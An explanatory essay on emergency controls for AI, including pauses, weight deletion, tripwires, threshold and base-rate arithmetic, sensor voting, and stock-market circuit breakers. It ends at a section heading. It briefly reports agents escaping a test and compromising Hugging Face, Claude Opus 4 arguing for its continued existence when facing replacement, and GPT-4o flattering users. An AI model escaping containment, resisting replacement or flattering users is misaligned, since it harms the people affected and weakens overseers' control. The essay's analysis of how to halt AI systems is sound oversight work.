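# Irreversible kill mechanisms and easily resumed pauses as emergency controls on AI

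## What tripwires, pauses and kill switches do

An emergency control on an AI system is a way to stop the system, or part of it, when something goes wrong. Two controls can look identical to users even though only one can be reversed. Suppose a developer believes a model has a dangerous fault and takes it offline, but keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If the alarm turns out to be mistaken, the developer can reload the weights and have the same model again. If the developer deletes the weights instead, users see the same error message, but if the alarm was mistaken and no copy survives, the developer has to pay to train the model again and will get a somewhat different one.

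Companies have both retired AI models while keeping their weights and deleted models outright, though not in emergencies. The AI developer Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It kept the weights because it had promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Clarifai, another AI company, said in April 2026 that it had deleted facial-recognition models and the 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid used to train them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai therefore cannot rebuild those models from the same photos.

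A pause leaves everything needed to resume intact, while an irreversible stop destroys something needed to resume or makes resuming very slow or expensive, though the difference is one of degree. "Kill switch" is the popular name for any emergency shutdown, reversible or not, and it misleads people about which controls are available. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, none of which has to be irreversible.

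### Triggers and responses

Every emergency control has a trigger (what a person or machine has to detect) and a response (what then stops), and either can fail while the other works. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The response worked, but the trigger failed because it relied on a person to notice the danger and decide to press the button.

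That was a missed trigger, meaning the stop did not activate when the danger came. The opposite mistake is a false trigger, where the stop activates when there is no danger. This can also cause harm, since an escalator that halts without warning can injure its riders.

Machines can detect problems instead. In *Deployment Corrections*, an incident-response plan for AI developers, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) see a case for automatic triggers where a system fails too fast for people to follow, or where a developer wants to be sure of honoring thresholds it set in advance. They would also keep manual triggers for dangers that monitoring misses and for decisions that need some thought.

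The party that detects the danger may not be the one running the system. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of an internal test. Of these, 700 compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

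### Two meanings of "tripwire"

A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that triggers a planned response when it is met. Writers on AI use the word for two rather different things.

A tripwire can be a capability that a developer tests for. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) uses such tripwires in "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. One of his six candidates is the ability to advise a nonexpert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. Since nobody can test such a capability by letting a model cause a catastrophe, he proposes "limit evals",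 the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle. For weapons, that might mean having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. Several companies have put such capability thresholds in their safety policies.

In the other use, the tripwire is a condition that people or machines monitor while the system runs. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested one to Hall: a chip in a data center that stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. This design would stop the system even if someone cut the line, but it would also stop the system whenever the line failed by accident.

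Software can do the same job on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how small AI systems called classifiers check requests to the company's Claude Fable 5 model and send those that look like requests for help with a cyberattack to a weaker model instead. Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to trip on many requests that are probably benign. This is acceptable because a false trigger only means that one user gets one answer from the weaker model, whereas a mechanism that deleted a model would need to be much harder to trigger.

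The two kinds of tripwire also need different resumption criteria, the conditions under which a stopped system may run again. A live condition can clear in minutes, but a dangerous capability stays in the model. A stop triggered by a capability test therefore has to last until the developer has better safeguards or a better test shows that the first result was wrong.

(The term "circuit breaker", common for automatic stops in engineering and finance, is also the name of an unrelated training method, which interrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output.)

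### The range of responses

O'Brien and colleagues list twenty measures that a developer can take against a model already in use, from blocking one user to physical destruction, and they expect developers to combine them. OpenAI combined two in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to an earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

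| Response | Loss | Time to resume (estimates, except where a case is named) | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling: fewer prompts per hour, fewer users | Speed and volume | Minutes, since only a setting changes | The developer or the company hosting the model |
| Disabling one capability, such as web browsing | That capability, and any product that needs it | Minutes to days | The developer, or whoever controls the tool |
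| Suspending access, for one customer or for all | Service to those customers | Hours if nothing needs fixing; 19 days for Claude Fable 5 | The developer or host, sometimes under government order |
| Rollback | Whatever the newer version did better | Service goes on; the GPT-4o switch took about 24 hours | The developer, if it kept the earlier version |
| Shutdown with weights kept | All service, and the applications built on it | Hours to weeks, depending on free servers and approvals | The developer or the data-center operator |
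| Deleting the weights | The model, and evidence about what went wrong | Months, for a new training run | Everyone who holds a copy, together |
| Destroying hardware | The machines, and any weights with no copy elsewhere | As long as it takes to find or buy other machines | The owner, or anyone with physical access |

Some plans are more drastic than the last row. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists escalating measures for containing a hostile AI system. It puts network shutdowns and denial of computing power at one level, and the shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure at the top. That top level is a last-resort control for when ordinary safeguards have failed, and it would mostly harm people who had nothing to do with the AI.

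The table sorts responses by what they do to the model, but they also differ in where they act. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out that a stop can act at many technical levels, from chips and buildings to software and network connections. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" with the technical power to carry out the stop, and the owner may not be the developer. A stop at each level can also be narrow or broad. An operator can block a single network address or cut the connections between many, and can disconnect one chip in a data center or the whole building.

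Broader stops tend to do more collateral damage, so Ji and colleagues say officials should look for the least disruptive one that will actually halt the incident. The choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to cut off that person's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to act together, and someone must first identify them. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation made a similar point to Hall, saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a worldwide one is close to impossible.

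How broad a shutdown is doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. Cutting the power to a whole data center is about as broad as a local stop gets, but the operator can switch the power back on. Deleting one specialized version of a model affects very few people, but it may be permanent.

### What makes a stop reversible

Reversibility is much better measured by the time and money needed to restore the service, and the information permanently lost, than by whether the switch can physically be turned back on.

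A pause can take weeks to undo even when the model's weights are never at risk. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US government order, and restored it on July 1. In between, the company trained a new classifier to block the technique that had worried the government, and the government had to lift its restrictions. Access through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow later. The restored service was also slightly worse, because the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often than before.

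Cost can keep a model offline even when no government requires it. Anthropic retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A retired model whose weights have been preserved can be brought back, but only if someone pays for the servers.

Backups, by contrast, can make a kill reversible. Fable 5 runs on several companies' clouds, so the destruction of one data center would be permanent, but the model would still be available elsewhere. Deletion is likewise final only if every holder of a copy deletes it. In a settlement with the photo company Everalbum, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the firm to delete, within ninety days, every model it had developed with illegally collected user data. Mintz (2024), a law firm, notes that the company later confirmed the deletion in a report to the FTC. The evidence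 for Clarifai's deletion is also the company's own statement. A developer's deletion would achieve very little for models whose weights are already public, and O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

Another argument for keeping weights is that it might improve the model's behavior. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and took misaligned actions when the scenario left it no other option. The company hopes that gentler retirement practices, including preserving weights, will make such behavior less likely, but the tests do not show that a promise to keep the weights would have changed the result.

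### Stopping and undoing

Even an instant stop prevents only future actions. Perez mentions agents that liquidate a portfolio or erase a filesystem. Switching off such an agent a minute later does not reverse the sale or restore the files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that other people and systems may already have acted on a model's output by the time anyone halts it, in which case the wider process can continue without the model. Undoing the damage requires separate preparation, such as file backups or payments that a bank can reverse.

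Stopping an AI system can also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the sudden loss of a model could lead to deaths. They therefore want developers to arrange a fallback that takes over the work while the system is off. In one of their scenarios, the most safety-critical customers move to less capable systems or to human operators. A fallback lets a hospital tolerate a false trigger. Without one, it has good reason to resist every stop, including justified ones.

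### Halting a deployment and halting development

The responses in the table all act on a model that already exists. A developer can also halt development, meaning it stops training or improving a model, whether or not anyone outside the company uses it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR, treats halting deployment and halting development separately because they guard against different dangers. Halting deployment keeps outsiders away from a dangerous capability. Halting development makes sense when the company cannot protect the model's weights from theft, or when it worries that the model will learn to deceive its developers, which may only be detectable during training.

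A pause doesn't prevent theft, because a thief can still copy a model from disk when customers can't reach it. The survey quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy that covers cases in which milder measures have failed. Under that policy, the company replaces the model with a weaker one if the safeguards against misuse fall short, but deletes the weights if the security falls short.

Slowing development does not stop a system that is already running. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research, and Perez observes that such proposals leave open how anyone would halt a system in operation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were running in an internal test, so someone had to stop the test itself. OpenAI had no public release to withdraw, and a slower schedule for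 the next model would not have affected the agents.

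## When a stop is worth the cost of a false trigger

Whoever controls a stop usually has to decide whether to use it before knowing if the danger is real. An operator who waits for certainty will allow some harm, and one who stops at every hint of trouble will bear the losses from many false triggers. Fruit growers face the same problem when they decide whether to protect their trees from a frost that may never come. Meteorologists often analyze such choices with a simple cost-loss model, as Roulston and Smith explain in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004). The same model applies to AI systems once it accounts for the possibility that a stop prevents only part of the harm.

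### The threshold rule

Let L be the loss if the danger is real and nobody stops the system, and let p be the probability that it is real. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of pL. Now suppose that a stop costs C and prevents a share e of the loss. The operator who uses it pays C whether or not the danger is real, and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

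which simplifies to

p > C/(eL).

So a stop is worth making when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of the stop divided by the loss it would prevent. Doctors have a similar rule for treating a patient who may not be ill. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends that rule to treatments that sometimes fail, the medical counterpart of e.

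In a hypothetical case, a danger would cause a loss of $1 billion. A pause costs $1 million and prevents half of the loss. An irreversible stop, such as deleting the model, costs $200 million and prevents all of it.

- The pause beats doing nothing when p is above 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%.
- The irreversible stop beats doing nothing when p is above 200/1,000, or 20%.
- The irreversible stop beats the pause when 200 is less than 1 + 500p, which means when p is above about 40%.

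Between 20% and 40%, deleting the model is better than doing nothing but worse than pausing it. Someone who argues for deletion because doing nothing would be worse can therefore be right about that and still recommend the wrong stop.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives the same three zones for medicine, using two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should leave the patient alone below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat at once above the higher one.

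Both C and e are easy to get wrong. C has to include any harm the stop itself does. In industrial plants, for example, a needless shutdown creates extra chances for human error during the restart, as Ye (2020) notes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. For deletion, e is 100% only if nobody else has a copy. If there's an even chance that a working copy survives, deletion prevents half of the expected loss, the same as the pause, but at 200 times the cost, so it would never be the better choice.

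### What an alarm means when danger is rare

To apply the rule, an operator needs a value for p, and people tend to overestimate it when an alarm goes off. Suppose the danger is present on 1 day in 10,000. A detector catches it 95% of the time and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of safe days. Over 10,000 days, the operator can expect 0.95 true alarms and about 10 false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 0.95 divided by 10.95, or 8.7%.

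The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare a danger was to begin with. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson applied the idea to software that looks for hackers and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. The example above shows why. Catching every danger instead of 95% of them would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To raise it to 50%, the engineers would have to cut false alarms by a factor of ten, to about one in every 10,500 safe days.

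An 8.7% chance of danger is more than forty times the threshold for a pause but less than half the threshold for the irreversible stop, so the operator should pause the model. Ignoring the alarm because it's probably false would be just as wrong as deleting the model because the alarm went off. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* likewise argues that acting on every sign of a hacker is expensive, but ignoring the signs makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

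Operators can often adjust the detector too, since many detectors produce a score and someone has to choose the cutoff for an alarm. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan shows that doctors will test too little if they treat a test's cutoff as fixed, because the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. The best cutoff also depends on what the alarm sets off, which is why a low one suits the Fable 5 classifiers.

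### Pausing first and escalating after a check

A pause gives the operator time to check an alarm again. Suppose this second check is independent of the first and confirms 95% of real dangers and 5% of false alarms. Over 10,000 days, the 0.95 expected true alarms would produce about 0.90 confirmed alarms, and the 10 false ones would produce about 0.5. A confirmed alarm would therefore be real about 64% of the time, well above the 40% at which the irreversible stop becomes better than the pause.

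If the second check finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.5%. That is still above the 0.2% threshold for a pause, so the operator should extend the pause for a third check. If that check is of the same quality and also finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.03%, and the system can run again.

The yearly totals show how much the order of the steps matters. The detector raises about 0.4 alarms a year. With no stops, the danger would cause an average loss of 36.5 a year.

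| Policy (invented example, millions of dollars a year) | Cost of stops | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible stop on every first alarm | 80 | 35 | −45 |
| Pause on every first alarm | 0.4 | 17 | 17 |
| Pause on the first alarm, irreversible stop if the check confirms it | 11 | 34 | 23 |

Using the irreversible stop on every alarm prevents the most harm but is still worse than having no control. Pausing prevents half as much harm at a two-hundredth of the cost. Combining the two works best, if the check finishes in time for the irreversible stop to prevent the rest of the loss. Even then, more than a third of the deletions would destroy a harmless model.

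The US military used a procedure like this for missile warnings during the Cold War. A declassified account published by the National Security Archive describes a false warning in which screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed a rapidly growing attack that no other command center could see. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The command took such steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because the steps would help the bombers survive a real attack and the crews could switch the engines off again. Officers elsewhere then convened a conference about the warning, which they upgraded to a "threat assessment conference" when more missiles appeared on the screens.

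Launching missiles in response would have been the irreversible step, and it needed much better evidence. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated two false alerts from June 1980. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the threat assessment conference checked the raw data from the early-warning sensors and found no launches. A single faulty computer chip had put random numbers of missiles on the screens.

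### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a name for what the operator gains by checking before deleting. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as building on a piece of wild land. If people will know more later about what the land is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra benefit, because they can still build on it later, whereas they can't unbuild. This extra benefit is the option value. (Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older idea about aversion to risk.)

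Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument using two periods. Someone who builds in the first period cannot undo it in the second. Someone who waits can learn what the land is worth and pick the better use. On average, the result of choosing after learning is at least as good as the result of choosing before, since the person can ignore the new information. The option value is the difference between the two averages.

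In the invented example, the operator has paused the model after the first alarm and must decide whether to delete it. If there's no way to learn more, the best choice is to keep the model and accept an expected loss of about $43 million, which is 8.7% of the $500 million that the pause doesn't prevent. If the operator can run the second check first and delete the model only if the check confirms the alarm, the expected cost drops to about $28 million. The operator should therefore be willing to pay up to about $16 million per alarm for the option to decide after the check.

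Fisher is clear that waiting has this value only if it brings new information. The economist Joshua Gans uses this point to argue against some pauses in AI. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, he thinks nobody can measure harms such as misinformation or lost jobs without releasing the technology. A pause would then teach people very little, and faster adoption would reveal the harms sooner. But the argument is weaker if nobody can withdraw the technology afterward, because discovering a harm is of little use when nobody can fix it.

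*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by scaling up. In its model, a developer can't reverse an expansion, so holding back today preserves the option of halting tomorrow if bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a cap on the technology's growth rate, adjusted as information comes in, gives society the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns. For an emergency stop, the lesson from both papers is that whoever pauses a system should plan what to find out during the pause.

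Option value seems to favor caution about irreversible stops, but it is also a reason to stop when the harm would be irreversible. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, observes that environmental policy involves two irreversibilities that "work in opposite directions". Money spent on a policy may be unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait, but pollution may also be permanent, which is a reason to act now.

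Pindyck gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and ends the emissions of a pollutant. Each ton of the pollutant now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, officials will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely, and they would adopt the policy then only if it's $30. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors acting immediately, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But acting now gives up a chance to save the money, and that chance is worth $1.330 billion, while the damage avoided by not waiting is worth $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million.

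Small changes reverse the result. If the pollutant takes twice as long to disappear, early action avoids damage worth $1.492 billion, and acting now is better. It is also better, by $98 million, if the pollutant disappears at the original rate but the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost when the damage turns out to be low.

The last of these results is probably the best argument for making AI stops reversible. An operator who can recover most of the loss from a false trigger can act on weaker evidence, and so can act earlier. In the invented example, the pause is justified at a hundredth of the probability that deletion needs.

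In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the same ideas to regulation in general. He advises regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size to buy an "option" to prevent it later, but warns that preventing one irreversible harm can sometimes cause another. Deleting a model that hospitals rely on might be an example.

The size of option values in practice is less certain. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, found only a handful of attempts to measure them. In one, on tropical forest in Costa Rica, uncertainty justified saving more of the forest, but it mattered much less than estimating ordinary values correctly, such as the forest's value to people in other countries. Anyone planning an AI stop should likewise spend more effort on estimating C, L and e than on refining the theory of waiting.

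### When the irreversible stop should come first

Suppose the loss in the invented example rises to 10,000 and the pause prevents only 5% of it. The detector is the same, so an alarm still means an 8.7% chance of danger. The expected loss is then 868 from doing nothing, 825 from pausing, and 200 from the irreversible stop. The stop is better than the pause whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%, so the operator should use it on the first alarm.

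A pause may prevent little harm if an AI agent has gained access to the controls that restart it, or if intruders in the company's network can start the model themselves. A pause also does nothing to prevent theft of the weights.

A pause may also leave the harmful part running, and the harm may occur before any second check. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in the development of more powerful AI. While the pause lasts, it removes the danger of creating a stronger model, but the models already in use remain as dangerous as before.

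If the second check could report before the harm was done, pausing and then escalating would have an expected cost of only about 68, even if the pause alone prevented just 5% of the harm. The irreversible stop, at 200, is the better choice only because there's no time for the check. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) similarly concludes that whether to wait for another weather forecast depends on the benefit of deciding early and on how much better the next forecast will be. So before building a mechanism that destroys a model on the first alarm, a developer should find out whether a faster check would be enough, since it might well be cheaper.

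A third reason to go straight to the irreversible stop is that the check can't change the decision. Karnofsky's capability tripwires are meant for threats that could do more than $100 billion of damage, so let L be 100,000 and let the pause prevent half the damage, as it did originally. Deletion then beats the pause whenever the probability of danger is above 0.4%. Even if the second check finds nothing, that probability is 0.5%, so the operator would delete the model whatever the result and has no reason to wait for it. A further check could make waiting worthwhile again, since two clear results would bring the probability down to 0.03%.

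The rule gives strange answers when losses are larger still. If L is above roughly $4 trillion, the everyday risk of 1 in 10,000 justifies deletion even without an alarm. Economists encounter the same problem when the loss is human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would sometimes give up a substantial share of all consumption to remove that risk, even when the risk seems almost negligible.

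That may be right. If a model really had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of killing everyone, nobody should run it. But that is an argument about whether to build or deploy the model, and an emergency control is the wrong way to settle it. The argument is also easy to abuse, because anyone who can choose L freely can justify any stop. So a developer who installs an irreversible stop should write down the loss it is meant to prevent and explain why a pause wouldn't prevent most of it.

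### Unknown probabilities and repeated pauses

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous AI behavior to within a factor of ten, and the example uses 1 day in 10,000 only for convenience. But the decision to pause doesn't depend much on the exact rate. With the same detector, pausing on the first alarm is right if the danger is present on more than about 1 day in 470,000, while deleting after a confirmed alarm is right only if it is present on more than about 1 day in 27,000.

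| Danger present on | Chance that a first alarm is real | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 1,000 | 49% | 95% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 8.7% | 64% |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 0.9% | 15% |

An operator whose estimate of the base rate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction will still be right to pause, but the same error can make a deletion unjustified. The case for starting with an easily resumed pause is therefore stronger when less is known about the probabilities.

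Gan takes a similar approach to another unknown, the productivity of safety research. No one has measured how much a month of such research reduces the danger, so Gan calculates the lowest productivity at which a regulator could still promise to limit both risk and delay. In the paper's main scenario, productivity must be at least 57% of the value fitted to expert judgments.

The cost of a pause may also change. A single pause in the example would be worth making even if it cost 43 instead of 1, so there's plenty of room for error. But the cost can grow with repetition, because customers who put up with one interruption might leave after the fifth. A company that runs a thousand systems, each with its own detector, would have about 400 alarms a year, nearly all of them false at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

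Pausing development does a different kind of harm, because each pause reduces a developer's lead over its rivals. Gan's scenario assumes that a leading developer can delay for 12 months in total before a rival catches up. An early false trigger can therefore leave no time for a pause when the danger is real.

People may also stop responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, q, to the cost-loss model to represent the probability that anyone acts on a warning. The expected cost when a warning goes out is then qC + (1 − q)pL. Because q depends on how many false alarms people have had, the threshold that would be best if everyone complied may not be the best one to use. If staff carried out only half of the pauses in the example, the yearly saving would fall from 17 to less than 9. Worse, Ye warns that industrial operators who lose trust in a safety device may bypass it altogether.

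### Requiring two of three sensors to agree

Engineers can also reduce false triggers when they design the stop. Refineries and chemical plants have automatic safety systems with valves that shut a process down when sensors detect a danger, such as excess pressure. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of "spurious trips", the industry's term for false triggers, as well as how reliably the system must work in a real emergency.

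A common design, written "2oo3" for "two out of three", has three sensors and shuts the process down when any two detect danger. A single failed sensor can therefore neither cause a false stop nor prevent a necessary one.

Simplified formulas for both kinds of failure come from Ye and from Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. Let λ be the rate at which a sensor silently loses the ability to detect a danger, and let τ be the time between tests that reveal such faults. A silent fault occurs, on average, halfway between two tests, so a single sensor is out of action for a fraction λτ/2 of the time. Let s be the rate at which a sensor raises a false alarm, and R the time it takes to repair. For three sensors, the false-trip formula is 6s²R, because any of the three can raise the first false alarm (3s) and either of the other two can then raise a second before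 the repair is finished (2sR).

The last two columns of the table come from a worked comparison in *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*. They give the average probability that the system would miss a danger and the probability that it has tripped for no reason.

| Sensors that must agree | Missed danger | Rate of false trips | Example: missed danger | Example: false trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
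| The only one (1oo1) | λτ/2 | s | 0.00054 | 0.00024 |
| Either of two (1oo2) | (λτ)²/3 | 2s | 0.000011 | 0.00048 |
| Both of two (2oo2) | λτ | 2s²R | 0.0011 | 0.0000053 |
| Two of three (2oo3) | (λτ)² | 6s²R | 0.000035 | 0.000016 |

With two sensors, designers have to choose between fewer missed dangers and fewer false trips. If either sensor can trip the system, it misses very few dangers but has twice as many false trips as a single sensor. If both must agree, false trips nearly disappear but the system misses twice as many dangers as a single sensor. A system with three sensors that trips when any two agree has about one-fifteenth as many false trips and missed dangers as a single sensor.

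The two-stage procedure for AI systems resembles the two-sensor designs. The first alarm is enough to trigger a pause, while deletion requires both the alarm and the check. Requiring both protects against needless deletion, but since each step catches 95% of real dangers, the procedure would escalate to deletion in only about 90% of them.

All of the formulas in the table assume that the sensors fail independently, which real sensors often don't. Three pressure gauges from the same factory may share a defect, or the same technician may have set all three wrong. Engineers allow for this with a factor β, the share of failures that affect every sensor at once. For two out of three, the probability of a missed danger becomes

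((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2

and the rate of false trips becomes

6(1 − β)²s²R + βs.

Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with one silent failure per million hours, a test once a year and a β of 10%, meaning that 10% of failures affect all the sensors at once. These shared failures account for about 87% of missed dangers. By the same formulas, three sensors would miss a danger 57 times less often than one if their failures were independent, but with a β of 10% they do so only about nine times less often. False trips fall by a factor of ten at most, however quickly the staff make repairs.

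The same problem would affect AI monitoring. Suppose a developer runs three detectors, each as good as the one in the invented example, and acts when two agree. An alarm would be real about 97% of the time if their errors were independent, enough to justify an irreversible stop without further checks, but only about 49% of the time if a tenth of their errors were shared. Shared errors could also undermine the second check in the two-stage procedure. If it wrongly confirmed more than about 14% of the first detector's false alarms, rather than 5%, a confirmed alarm would no longer justify deletion. That could easily happen if both used the same logs or the same AI model.

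A false alarm in 1979 shows how misleading agreement can be. A technician mistakenly put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defense command. The computer sent the data across the US nuclear command network, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Matching reports from any number of command posts would have added no evidence that the attack was real, because they all got their information from the same tape. The radar stations made their own observations, and when the warning center contacted them, they weren't detecting any missiles.

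## What trading halts have shown

Stock exchanges have the most experience with automatic stops that are easy to lift. A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that halts trading when prices move by a set amount, and US exchanges have had them since 1988. A halt destroys nothing, since traders keep their shares and the exchange reopens minutes or hours later. Under the threshold rule, a stop that does so little harm can be worth making on weak evidence. But some halts were unnecessary, and China withdrew its circuit breaker after four days.

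### How exchanges stop trading

Circuit breakers came out of the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost 22.6% in a day. By the middle of the next day, heavy selling had overwhelmed the exchanges. Trading in individual stocks stopped at unpredictable times, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. A government task force argued that a crash like this would halt the markets one way or another, so the halts should be planned. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators, later gave the same reason for circuit breakers, saying that a planned halt replaces chaotic ones and gives people time to work out what is happening. Circuit breakers were not meant to keep prices from reaching a new level.

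| Rule | First halt | Later halts |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1988 | 250 points (then about 12%): one hour | 400 points (then about 20%): two hours |
| US, October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%): 30 minutes | 550 points (7.1%): one hour |
| US, April 1998 | 10%: 30 minutes or one hour | 20%: one or two hours, or the rest of the day; 30%: rest of the day |
| US, now | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes; 20%: rest of the day |
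| China, January 2016 | 5%, up or down: 15 minutes | 7%, up or down: rest of the day |
| South Korea, 2026 | 8%: 20 minutes | 15%: 20 minutes; 20%: rest of the day |

All of these thresholds are changes in an index since the previous day's close. The current US rule uses the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large companies. Schaeffer's Investment Research explains in *Black Monday anniversary a look at stock market meltdowns* (2017) that the 7% and 13% halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., so a fall of that size later in the day does not stop the market from closing normally.

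A separate US mechanism, limit up-limit down, covers individual stocks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved it in May 2012 to prevent trades during sudden large price moves, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. The exchanges calculate a stock's average price over the past five minutes and forbid trades too far from it. For most large companies, the limit is 5% during most of the day, so if the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $95 for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for at least five minutes. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction, collecting orders and picking the price at which the most shares can change hands.

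A price limit is narrower than a halt because it blocks only trades at extreme prices and lets others continue. Hong Kong relies on price limits. When the price of a major stock moves too far in five minutes, trading continues for another five, but only within a fixed price range.

### The halt of October 27, 1997

The US circuit breakers first tripped on October 27, 1997, during a sell-off that began with financial turmoil in Asia. SEC staff reconstructed the day in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. When trading resumed, the Dow fell quickly, and at 3:30 it reached the second threshold, a 550-point loss, which closed the market half an hour early. The next morning the Dow dropped another 188 points, then rallied and finished the day up 4.7%.

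The government's Working Group concluded that the halt, the first use of the circuit breakers, was unnecessary. The exchanges' computers were coping well, and 350 points was a fall of only 4.54%, which the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945.

The main fault was that the threshold was a fixed number of points while the market kept rising. The original 250 points were about 12% of the Dow in 1988. By 1996 they were 4.1%, and the SEC was urging exchanges to loosen the rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but that wasn't enough, and in April 1998 they switched to percentages, which they converted into points every quarter. While the exchanges were considering the change, the SEC told Congress that thresholds of 10% and 20% would have tripped in only two market events since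 1915.

A tripwire on an AI service could go out of date in the same way. If a developer paused a model after 1,000 suspicious requests in a day, growth in use would eventually trigger the pause even if the share of suspicious requests never changed.

SEC staff called the first halt that day "benign but of little utility". The second, which closed the market early, was worse because it could have caused severe losses on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices. Investors may also have sold faster in the last 24 minutes because they feared being unable to sell once the market closed. Some of that selling seems to have moved to the futures market, where orders went through faster, and stock prices followed futures down. Under the 1998 rules, a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. therefore no longer halted trading.

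### Five seconds in May 2010

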